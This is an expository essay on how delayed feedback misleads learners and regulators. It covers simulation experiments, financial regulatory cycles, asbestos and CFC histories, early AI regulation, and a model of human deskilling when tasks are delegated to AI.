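The students had mainly learned how big the market would be. When demand was 10% higher, they raised their capacity target by about 5% in the first game but only 3% in the last, so they came to give less weight to current sales. They also never learned to allow for the delay in adding capacity. If sales grew by 10% in a quarter, the rule raised its target by a further 32% to prepare for more growth. Even in their fifth game, the students raised theirs by only about 1%.

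In the final game, one student immediately built capacity for about 2 million units and kept it at that level until the 30th quarter, although orders passed 5 million. This approach was tolerable because the number of potential customers was the same in every game. It would be useless for a product whose market was ten times larger or smaller.

### Why late results teach the wrong lesson

Suppose a factory makes 100 units a month when its staff maintain the machines. If they skip maintenance and spend the time on production, they make 10 more units that month. But each month of skipped maintenance causes wear that permanently lowers monthly output by 5 units, starting three months later.

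| Month | Maintenance | Output | What the manager may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Done | 100 | |
| 2 | Skipped | 110 | Skipping maintenance works |
| 3 | Skipped | 110 | |
| 4 | Skipped | 110 | |
| 5 | Skipped | 105 | The staff are slacking |
| 6 | Skipped | 100 | They need more pressure |
| 7 | Done | 85 | Maintenance makes things worse |
| 8 | Done | 80 | |
| 9 | Skipped | 85 | Skipping maintenance works after all |

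The manager credits the immediate gain to skipping maintenance, but the losses arrive later and seem to have another cause. In month 5 the manager has changed nothing since month 4, so the staff seem to be the obvious cause. In month 7 the manager returns to the policy of month 1, but it gives a worse result because the machines are now in worse condition. Good records might not help much at first, because total output doesn't fall behind that of a well-maintained factory until month 9.

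In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman describe real managers who fell into this trap. At a manufacturing company that Repenning and Sterman studied, managers who pressed staff to work harder saw output rise quickly, but the damage from neglected maintenance and improvement came later. Managers in this position can come to believe that their workers are lazy and that the production process can't be improved, much as beer game players blamed their customers.

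Better reasoning may not be enough to overcome a wrong estimate of a delay. In *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), Rahmandad and his co-authors simulated four ways of learning how to divide time between production, maintenance and process improvement. The simplest was to do more of whatever had worked before. The most sophisticated used statistical regression and was given the form of the equation linking effort to output. All four found the best division when they had the right figure for each delay. With the wrong figure, they learned much more slowly, and in many runs they kept changing the division or settled on a worse one. The simulated learners could adjust only how the time was divided, whereas a real manager might also notice that the assumed delay was wrong.

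Good early results can also hide overuse of a natural resource. People often blame overfishing on competition, because each fisher wants to catch the fish before rivals do. The researcher Erling Moxnes removed competition by giving each participant sole control of a fish stock that nobody had fished before. According to Größler and Strohhecker's *Tangible Stock/Flow Experiments*, 74% of them still bought too many boats. An untouched stock can support large catches for a while even as it shrinks, and by the time catches fall, the owner has already paid for the boats. Moxnes also found overuse by single owners of reindeer pasture.

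### Do longer delays do more damage?

In a 2009 study by Moxnes and Jensen, high school students used a drinking simulator to choose how many bottles of beer to drink every 15 minutes, aiming for a blood alcohol level of 0.8 grams per litre. They overshot the target by an average of 21% when alcohol took about 4 minutes to pass through the stomach, and by 86% when it took 22 minutes. With the shorter delay, most of the alcohol from one decision would have reached the blood before the next, whereas with the longer delay much of it was still in the stomach.

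Other results are less clear. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), people did worse when their actions fed back more strongly on the disturbance they were trying to control, but the length of the delay had no detectable effect. Diehl and Sterman (1995) varied both the delay and the strength of the feedback in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, which Rahmandad and colleagues count among the studies in which delay made decisions worse. The results may differ because, in the mathematics of correction, the harm from a delay depends on how strongly people respond while they wait.

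Delay can also change which strategy people prefer. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, had people run a simulated service company. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, an early account of the work, gives results for 249 online participants. Participants could make quick profits by keeping pay low and jobs simple, or earn 50% more in the long run by investing in well-paid, skilled staff. They practised for four rounds of 24 quarters each and then chose a final strategy.

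Longer delays pushed participants towards quick returns. On average, they chose lower pay and simpler jobs, which also lowered their profits. The long delay reduced profits about twice as much as adding random variation to the results did. But delay, random variation and personal characteristics such as age and education together explained only 7% of the differences in profit.

### What helps people improve?

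One possible remedy is to make the supply line visible. Größler and Strohhecker tested this by asking 71 business students in Germany to pour red water through a glass funnel into a beaker, stopping in time to hit a mark at 98 millilitres. The students could see all the water still on its way to the beaker, and they earned more for being accurate and fast.

The students missed the mark by an average of 21% on the first attempt and 18% on the second, a difference that could be due to chance. They got faster, taking 6.9 seconds instead of 8.1. On the second attempt, 34 students poured too much and 30 too little, so many had probably allowed for the water in the funnel but misjudged how much there was. Two attempts are not much practice, and a display that gave the amount in the funnel as a number might have helped more.

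Knowing that a problem is complicated doesn't enable people to solve it, either. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) compared two ways of presenting results to people managing a changing system. The participants' written reasons showed they were aware of the complications, but they could not deal with them effectively in either format.

A decision rule can do the calculation for people. The rule in Paich and Sterman's experiment needed only costs, industry sales, unfilled orders and current capacity, and it beat the students in 87% of games. But a rule like this helps only if someone understands the system well enough to write it and keeps checking that it still fits the system.

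Some evidence also supports using simulators and group work. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies in which people built or used models of changing systems. In experiments by Gary and Wood, people who understood a few key relationships made better decisions, even without an accurate picture of the whole system. Simulators seem to work better when they start simple, show how the system is built and end with a guided discussion.

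Building a model as a group often improves communication and agreement, but according to one of the reviewed studies, there is no clear evidence that it works. Agreement can also mean that people are merely conforming, as some did in the climate task.

Practice clearly improves performance on the same task, but it's still largely unknown whether these gains last or transfer to new problems. O'Neill and colleagues found that most studies tested people within minutes or hours. An earlier review that they cite concluded that you can't tell how well people understand a simulator from how well they perform in it, or the reverse. Someone can get good at a game without learning anything that applies outside it. Größler and Strohhecker's results are also discouraging, because students who did well on written accumulation tasks were no more accurate with the funnel.

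### Would experts and institutions do better?

Health ministries and central banks have specialists, forecasting models and decades of records that students in a laboratory lack. Researchers who study decisions in natural settings, such as Gary Klein, also argue that the errors come from artificial tasks and that people cope well in everyday life. The funnel experiment weakens this argument, since students were still inaccurate when the task was physical. Booth Sweeney and Sterman reply that modern decisions often resemble the artificial tasks because they involve abstract and distant quantities. Neither point shows that an institution would do as badly as a student.

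Rahmandad and Gary tested experienced managers as well as the general public. Delays led both groups to favour strategies with quick returns. The managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, and did worse than the public when those beliefs didn't fit the task. Experience may therefore be a disadvantage with a new kind of slow harm, if experts expect it to behave like the harms they already know.

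Learning is in some ways easier in the laboratory than in an institution. Paich and Sterman's students got accurate results after every decision and went through 50 simulated years in ten days, while a manager may change jobs before the results of a single decision arrive. Paich and Sterman point out that industries with long delays, such as shipping and commercial property, employ plenty of specialists but are less stable than services. These industries differ from services in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the instability comes from misjudging delays.

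In *'Behavioural System Dynamics'*, a sceptical review, Lane (2017) accepts that people make these errors and calls for more research on them, but he worries that researchers might only give new names to things they already know. He considers it essential that their explanations suggest how to improve matters. He also cites what Forrester and Peter Senge called the ultimate test of a model, which is whether policies that work in the model also improve the real system.

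O'Neill and colleagues' review found no field evidence that working with a model improves real decisions. All eight of the reviewed studies that measured how well people made decisions were laboratory experiments. Such training may still help outside the laboratory, but those studies did not test it there.

Lane suggests that people forget earlier orders partly because it is hard to keep track of them under time pressure. That can't be the whole explanation, because players in Sterman's capital equipment game made the same mistake with as much time as they wanted. Lane also gives a reason not to expect too much of institutions. He argues that organisations don't adopt a solution just because it is correct, since politics, culture and power affect what they do. In England's child protection system, well-meant policies had harmful knock-on effects that their designers didn't foresee.

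Institutions can still design their routines to allow for delays. Sterman describes work by McCarthy and colleagues on anaemia in dialysis patients, whose haemoglobin responds to treatment only after a delay. They modelled the delay and used the model to show how a new treatment protocol stabilises haemoglobin levels, improves patients' results and lowers costs. A doctor who follows such a protocol doesn't have to learn about the delay through trial and error. But a society facing a new slow harm may get only one attempt, without the many cases a clinic can use to test and refine its protocol.

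## Do regulators swing between doing too little and doing too much?

Banking crises recur, so financial regulators get more practice than most institutions at correcting harms that surface late. Many scholars think they repeat the same cycle anyway. In quiet years, people forget the last disaster and let the rules weaken, while risks build up unseen. When the next crisis comes, legislators pass many new rules at once. Then the public loses interest and the rules weaken again. If this is right, gradual correction does too little most of the time and too much just after each disaster.

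### Attention that comes and goes

The economist Anthony Downs described the public's part in this cycle in a 1972 article, *Up and Down with Ecology*. He called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are eager to solve the problem quickly. Next they realise how much a solution would cost. Their interest declines, and finally another problem replaces the first. But Downs did not think everything returned to where it started, because the agencies and programmes created during the enthusiasm usually survive.

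He expected this to happen mostly with problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and aren't exciting enough to stay in the news. Many slow harms fit that description.

In a study of US government organisations, Peters and Hogwood (1985) found that activity in a policy area usually peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards. This supports Downs on timing, but it doesn't show that the activity was excessive. Nisbet (2006) noted that researchers had often observed waves of media attention but had done little to test what causes them.

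Judging whether regulators have done too much or too little requires a standard. In *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, the political scientist Moshe Maor defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes costs without producing benefits to offset them, and an underreaction as one that produces a smaller net benefit than some alternative would have. Both definitions depend on knowing what would have happened otherwise, which regulators rarely know. If no crisis follows a new rule, the rule may have prevented one, or perhaps none would have happened anyway.

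### How quiet years can wear rules away

Even rational voters who remember past crises can let rules weaken. *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under- and Over-Regulation* (Aizenman, 2009) shows how this could happen in a simple model where a financial crisis costs each person it hits a quarter of a year's income. A crisis is certain to hit 30% of people, and everyone else has a 50% chance of escaping. Rules make a crisis less likely but cost everyone money. The majority decides how much to spend on them, and because its members might escape a crisis, it wants weaker rules than would be best for the population as a whole.

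Nobody knows how likely a crisis would be without rules. People start with an estimate and lower it after each quiet year, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose they begin as if they had already watched ten years, five of them with a crisis. After t quiet years, their estimate is 5/(10 + t). Suppose also that the true chance without rules is 50% a year and never changes. Aizenman's equations, with his settings for costs and effectiveness, then give these results:

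| Quiet years so far | Believed chance of a crisis without rules | Share of income the majority spends on rules | Actual chance of a crisis next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.6% | 21% |
| 1 | 45% | 2.2% | 25% |
| 2 | 42% | 1.9% | 28% |
| 3 | 38% | 1.5% | 32% |
| 4 | 36% | 1.0% | 38% |
| 5 | 33% | 0 | 50% |

After five quiet years, the majority stops paying for rules, and the chance of a crisis has more than doubled. A planner with the same beliefs who cared about everyone equally would still spend 2.0%, but would stop after ten quiet years because the planner is learning from the same run of luck. Aizenman's paper gives a larger gap between the planner and the voters, but his figures for the planner fit a population in which 70% of people are certain to be hit, not the 30% he assumes.

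Voters drop the rules sooner when they have less experience to go on. If they started with the equivalent of two years' experience, including one year with a crisis, they would drop the rules after a single quiet year. The rules would last ten years if voters started with the equivalent of 20 years' experience. Aizenman concludes that a run of good luck does the most damage after an unprecedented change, such as the arrival of new financial products.

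Aizenman's basic formula probably overstates how fast support for regulation falls in quiet years, because it doesn't account for the rules' role in preventing crises. A careful voter would learn less about the underlying risk from a quiet year under strong rules than from one under weak rules. But Aizenman also shows that voters can't fully make this adjustment if they can't see how hard regulators are working. In that case, regulators who prevent a crisis make the world look safer than it is, which erodes support for their work.

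The model explains a burst of rules after a crisis much less well. If a crisis comes in the sixth year, the believed chance rises only to 6/16, or 38%, and the majority goes back to spending 1.3% of income, half of what it spent at the start. Learning from rare events can therefore lead to too little regulation, but here it doesn't lead to too much. Aizenman does expect overregulation after an unexpectedly costly crisis, but his argument for it isn't part of the model. He argues that strict rules stop some entrepreneurs from getting loans, and that those who would have succeeded don't know it, so they don't lobby against the rules.

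### Three accounts of financial regulation

Ideally, financial rules would tighten during booms, when people borrow too much, and relax after crashes, when credit is scarce. They usually do the opposite, according to the law professor McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*. Part of the explanation is psychological, since people give too much weight to recent and vivid events. Another part is political. Banks lobby all the time, whereas the public pays attention only after a crash. McDonnell sorts scholars' views of the result into three accounts:

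| Account | In booms | After crises | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess in both phases | Industry gets the rules weakened too much | Angry voters get rules that are too strict | About right on average |
| Excess after crises | Rival interests keep each other in check, and some loosening helps | Legislators pass bad rules in a hurry | Too strict |
| Excess in booms | Industry gets the rules weakened far too much | Public pressure makes necessary rules possible | Too weak |

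The Yale law professor Roberta Romano is the leading defender of the second account. She argues that legislators act after a crisis because voters demand it, when they know least about its causes. The resulting laws are hard to repeal, because repeal requires the agreement of both houses of Congress and usually the president, and by then some groups have come to depend on them. Each crisis therefore adds new rules to the existing ones, a pattern she calls the iron law of financial regulation.

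In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), Romano tested part of this claim on 25 major US banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Ten were passed during a crisis or within two years of its end. She counted words that impose duties on firms, and conditional words that make a text more complicated. Both were three to four times as common in the crisis laws as in the others. Regulation also grew faster after crisis laws, but unevenly. The volume of rules grew at a compound rate of 12% around the Great Depression and 11% around the 2008 crisis, but only 2% around the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many American mortgage lenders failed.

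Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve" in financial reform. After a crisis, an angry majority briefly overcomes the financial industry. Once the anger fades, the industry wins again and wears the reforms away, because a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake.

Coffee's main evidence is what happened to the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation. It required regulators to curb bonuses that reward dangerous risks. They proposed rules in 2011 and again in 2016 but never adopted any. The act also imposed stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, which exempted about two dozen banks. Coffee warned that Countrywide, the largest American subprime mortgage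 lender before the 2008 crisis, had been in the size range Congress was exempting. Silicon Valley Bank was also in that range, with about $209 billion in assets shortly before it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review listed the weaker standards among the causes of the failure, along with bad management and slow supervision.

Romano and Coffee could both be right about what each examined. Romano's counts show how much text the rules contain, not whether anyone enforces it. A new exemption can add conditional words to a rule while weakening it. Coffee's examples show that the industry won several important fights, but he chose them because they illustrate a retreat. He also accepts that haste can produce bad rules. He thinks $50 billion was probably too low a threshold, and that a 2002 requirement to audit companies' internal controls cost small firms too much.

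McDonnell prefers the first account, mainly because of which rules survived from the 1930s. Congress created federal deposit insurance after the crash, and almost nobody now wants to abolish it. It also authorised caps on the interest that banks could pay savers, which most economists consider a mistake and which have largely gone. If bad rules tend to disappear and good ones to stay, a badly timed process can still lead to reasonable rules over several decades. But McDonnell concedes that the evidence is too weak to settle the matter, and that scholars tend to see what they expect. He also reports that Congress loosened the rules on selling shares in 2012, less than two years after Dodd-Frank, which is a counterexample to the cycle itself because memories of the crisis could not have faded so soon.

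The oldest example in this literature, Britain's Bubble Act of 1720, is also weaker than it looks. The act restricted the creation of companies. Coffee and *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) both trace the cycle back to it and present it as a reaction to the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares, but Parliament passed it in June 1720, before the shares collapsed. Coffee himself notes that the company supported the act as a way to get rid of competitors. The repeal fits the pattern better, since it came in 1825 at the height of another boom.

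### Is delay to blame, or politics?

Even a well-meaning corrector can overshoot by responding strongly to old information. Some badly timed financial regulation resembles this. The Volcker Rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that restricts banks from trading securities for their own profit, took effect in July 2015, about seven years after the crisis it was meant to keep from recurring.

Governments loosened rules during booms even when they had been warned, which delay doesn't explain. In the 1990s Brooksley Born, who headed the US agency that oversees futures trading, repeatedly objected to the lack of oversight of derivatives, the contracts that later helped spread the 2008 crisis. According to Almasi and colleagues, the government responded by rushing through a law that protected the market from her agency. The warnings came in time, but the people in charge had reasons not to act on them.

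Almasi and colleagues offer an explanation for these swings that doesn't involve lobbying. In their model, voters can't judge how risky a new financial product is, and they want to re-elect politicians who can. A competent politician who knows the product is fairly safe deregulates more than is justified, because an incompetent one wouldn't dare to. If the product is dangerous, the competent politician regulates too much for the same reason. The swings get worse as the electorate becomes more polarised. Almasi and colleagues did not test the model against data.

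Coffee's comparison with Europe also suggests a political cause. The 2008 crisis hit both the United States and Europe, but by 2018 only the United States had retreated much from its reforms. Coffee suggests that American lobbyists need to win over only the president or one dominant party, whereas no single election can change the European Union's direction. Europe had also reformed more slowly and perhaps less, so it may have had less to undo.

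Some overreactions aren't mistakes. *Policy overreaction* (Maor, 2012) linked excessive policies to overconfidence, but Maor now argues that officials sometimes choose to do too much. In the 2008 crisis, central banks lent freely although nobody could tell what the collateral was worth. Within a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Congress had authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system, which it cut to $475 billion once the panic was over. In 2012 Mario Draghi, the head of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. If he had set a limit, investors might have tested it.

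These cases don't fit easily with Maor's own definition, because stopping a panic is a large benefit that could offset the cost. He deals with this by including policies that officials themselves regard as disproportionate. To show that an overreaction was deliberate, he says, researchers need evidence that officials saw it as an overreaction, set the policy accordingly and debated it carefully. Without such evidence, it's easy to describe a mistake as a strategy afterwards.

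A strong response makes the most sense for a bank run, which grows by the hour and stops soon after the rescue begins. It makes less sense for a slow harm, because officials can't tell for years whether they have done enough, and so can't cut back as Congress did.

Maor also describes deliberate underreaction. He cites Britain's approach to climate adaptation, which favours measures that are worthwhile however the climate changes. That keeps costs down, but he argues that it left the country poorly prepared for winter floods.

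### Asbestos and CFCs

Slow harms to health show much less sign of swinging. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories first published in 2001, includes asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose dust causes lung disease and cancer. These are the main dates for Britain, most of them from the chapter by Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*:

| Year | What happened | Years since the first warning |
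|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, reports that asbestos dust is injuring workers | 0 |
| 1931 | The first rules on asbestos dust | 33 |
| 1969 | Updated rules, with a limit on fibres in factory air | 71 |
| 1998 | The government decides to ban white asbestos, the last type in use | 100 |

The length of the delay depends on what counts as effective action. The 1931 rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. The United States took even longer to ban asbestos. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* puts the delay at 126 years from Deane's warning and reports that industry groups spent the 1990s and 2000s trying to cast doubt on the science.

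Some of the delay came from the diseases themselves. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes the dust, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. This creates a problem that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". If working conditions keep improving, the evidence of harm always comes from earlier conditions. In the 1950s, the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. But the factory had improved its dust control since those workers started, and few people had worked long enough in the new conditions to show whether they were safe.

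But officials also missed evidence they could have checked in days. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said that ten people were working in the room when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. Nobody investigated his claim. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a government study found lung scarring in 66% of workers with 20 or more years of exposure to asbestos, and in none of those with less than four years.

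Public attention affected the timing of the rules. After a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman dying of mesothelioma, the British government introduced a licensing system and lower dust limits. But the formal limits became stricter at each step, and the main failure was in enforcement. The record shows a century of doing too little, rather than a swing between too little and too much. In 1999, researchers expected about 250,000 cases of mesothelioma in the European Union over the following 35 years.

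Governments acted much faster on CFCs, the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning that they could damage the ozone layer to 1974, though it accepts that people may have missed earlier clues. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 on the basis of a chemical forecast, seven years before scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987, 13 years after the warning, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production worldwide. Action was easier partly because a few large companies made most of the CFCs and substitutes were feasible.

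### How often are early warnings false?

Case histories like these can't show how often regulators should believe a warning, because the agency chose mostly cases in which the harm turned out to be real. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite mistake, in which a government takes precautions against a harm that turns out not to exist. The search began with *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, for which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature and from interviews with experts on regulation.

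Only four of the cases proved to be real false alarms. The website Irish Environment lists them as swine flu in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In about 30 of the other cases, the evidence showed that the risk was real. In the remaining 54 or so, the risk was still uncertain or had been defined in a misleading way. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions where they are warranted.

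The count shows that critics of precaution have often used bad examples, but it doesn't mean that only 4 in 88 precautions are unnecessary. The 88 cases are accusations that somebody published or remembered, and nobody knows how many precautions there were altogether or how many were pointless but too minor to attract a complaint. Without the uncertain cases, the false alarms make up 4 of about 34, or roughly one in eight. Some of the uncertain cases may also turn out to be false alarms.

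It's also harder to prove that a harm doesn't exist than to find one that does. A ban removes the exposure that researchers would need to study, so an unnecessary ban may stay in the uncertain group forever. A simple count also misses economists' most common complaint, that governments regulate real but small risks far too strictly. To judge that, researchers would have to compare the costs and benefits of each rule.

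Politics has a known bias towards doing too little about slow harms. The European Environment Agency points out that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of inaction come later and are spread more widely.

### Does AI regulation show the pattern?

Governments began writing rules for advanced AI in earnest in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew public attention. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The European Union agreed on its AI Act that December, and Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024.

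Several of these rules soon met a retreat:

- On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order.
- In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed its law from February to June 2026.
- On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

Other decisions preserved or added AI regulation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to stop states from regulating AI. California's governor had vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024, but he signed a narrower one in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

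This resembles Downs's cycle in that rules followed a surge of attention and some then weakened. It also fits Aizenman's point that vigilance fades fastest when people have little experience of a danger. The European proposal counts against Coffee's idea that Brussels is well protected from this kind of retreat. But unlike the crisis laws in finance, the first wave of AI rules responded mainly to forecasts and public concern rather than to a disaster. There are also other explanations for the retreat. The United States had a new president, companies lobbied hard, governments worried about falling behind China, and the Commission said the technical standards firms needed were not ready.

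Three years of decisions aren't enough to establish a cycle. The evidence would have to cover at least one full turn, and preferably several, in which rules weaken, harm follows and governments tighten the rules again. Even Romano's study, which covers about a century of American banking, includes only three crises.

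## Why can delegation look beneficial long before its costs appear?

Some slow harms begin with a real improvement. When people delegate a task to an AI system, the work often gets better or faster straight away. If they then lose the ability to do it unaided because they stop practicing (deskilling), the loss comes later and may not affect their results while the AI is available. Researchers have built several models of this pattern, starting with one about factories.

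### The capability trap

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) treats output as the product of time spent working and the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Capability is a stock. Repairs, training and better methods add to it, while wear and outdated procedures drain it. Working 20% longer might raise output by 20%, but only while the overtime lasts, whereas improving capability also raises the output of later hours.

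Cutting maintenance and training raises output at first and lowers it later, as in the example of the factory that skipped maintenance. If the manager then makes up the shortfall by taking more hours from maintenance and training, capability falls further. Repenning and Sterman call this reinforcing loop the capability trap. Restoring maintenance looks like a mistake at first because mechanics have to shut down working machines to service them, so output falls and costs rise before breakdowns become rarer.

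Early success can also mislead managers about where the extra output came from. Suppose a plant needs six more hours of productive work per person each week, and the manager pressures the staff. They find two hours by cutting breaks and four by quietly skipping training and maintenance. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three.

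The chemical company DuPont seems to have been in this trap. In 1991 it found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its uptime was 10–15% lower. A team at DuPont built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game, which about 1,200 people had played by the end of 1992. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

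BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the game in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had seen the same thing happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

DuPont's comparison group makes its results more convincing, although the plants that joined may already have been better run. Lima had no comparison group, and its staff were also trying to save a refinery that BP had said it would close.

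In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) compared two programmes that the same executive led at an American carmaker's electronics division. One cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. The other aimed to speed up product development and missed most of its goals. At the first programme's pilot factory, production time halved within a year, whereas better ways of developing products can take several years to produce results. This fits the idea that people give up on improvements with long delays. But the researchers deliberately chose one dramatic success and one failure, and relied mainly on interviews afterwards, so other differences between the programmes could explain the results.

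### Taking over from a machine

In a factory with little automation, lost skill eventually shows up as lower output, but automation can hide the loss until the machine fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched, ready to take over.

Operators of an automated plant usually have to take over when something has gone wrong. They then need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand and know less about what it is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which nobody can do in a sudden emergency.

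Part of the skill operators lose through delegation is the ability to correct under delay. An experienced operator can bring a plant's output to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that fine judgment of how much to adjust and when is especially likely to fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching screens may make the plant oscillate. While waiting to see the effect of an adjustment, this operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was wrong.

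She also pointed to a much longer delay. The operators who supervised the first automated plants had learned by running them manually, and their successors would not have that experience. A company could therefore automate a plant, see its staff handle every emergency well for 20 years, and discover only after they retire that their successors lack the skills to do the same.

Watching the machine does not replace practice. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if a company has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way of knowing which decisions to reject. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most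 reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and it doesn't estimate how quickly skills fade. It also deals with operators whose employers have decided what to automate, whereas people who use AI assistants often choose how much to delegate and can change their minds as their skill changes.

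### A model of skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model the choice to delegate for a person who does many similar tasks. The person's skill, θ (theta), runs from 0 to 1, and delegation, p, is the share of tasks they hand to an AI. The AI's skill, θₐ, is fixed. The average error on a task is (1 − θ)² if the person does it and (1 − θₐ)² if the AI does. A person with a skill of 0.4 therefore has an average error of 0.36, while an AI with a skill of 0.5 has an average error of 0.25.

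Skill changes at the rate

θ′ = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning, which is faster when people do more tasks themselves and have more left to learn. The second represents forgetting, which is faster when they delegate more and have more skill to lose. Δ (delta) sets the strength of forgetting compared with learning. The factor in front of the brackets keeps skill between 0 and 1.

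Delegation changes at the rate

p′ = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The square brackets contain the person's error minus the AI's. The person delegates more when the AI does better and less when it does worse. κ (kappa) sets how quickly this habit changes. This is error-driven correction, but the person responds only to errors in today's work and ignores what delegation does to their skill.

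If delegation were fixed, skill would settle at a single level. With Δ at 2, someone who always delegated 30% of their tasks would end up with a skill of 0.54, wherever they started. When delegation responds to results, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, and a less skilled person can cross it by delegating less.

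Huang and Vishnoi's standard example has an AI skill of 0.5, κ of 3, Δ of 2, a starting skill of 0.4 and starting delegation of 30%. Solving the equations numerically gives the following path, next to that of the same person without AI:

| Time | Skill without AI | Error without AI | Skill with AI | Share delegated | Error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.33 |
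| 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 32% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 36% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.11 | almost 100% | 0.25 |

The AI helps at first, but performance with it falls below the no-AI path at time 0.26. By time 0.74, the person without AI performs better than the AI itself. These times are in arbitrary units and can't be converted to months.

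The person using AI is unlikely to notice this. Their own skill keeps rising until about time 1.7. Their error falls to 0.29, rises to 0.31, then settles at 0.25, so it is never worse than when they started. The AI also does better at every point than they could alone, which makes it seem sensible to delegate more. A comparison of their work before and after they adopted AI would show only an improvement.

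The loss would become obvious if the AI disappeared. At time 10, the person's error without it would be 0.79, more than twice what it was at the start. They would need about 2.2 units of practice to regain their original skill.

A small difference in how much a person delegates at the start can change the long-term outcome. For a person with a skill of 0.4, the boundary between outcomes is at about 24% delegation. If this person had started by delegating 20% of their tasks instead of 30%, their skill would have overtaken the AI's and they would eventually have stopped delegating.

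### What happens when the AI is better?

Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill moves the boundary down, so that more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome. They also show that the AI user's advantage can last much longer. Solving the equations for three levels of AI skill, with the other settings unchanged, shows how large both effects are:

| AI skill | Delegation above which a person with a skill of 0.4 ends up with none | Time until the no-AI path is better, starting from 30% delegation | Final error with AI |
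|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | under 1% | about 11 | 0.01 |

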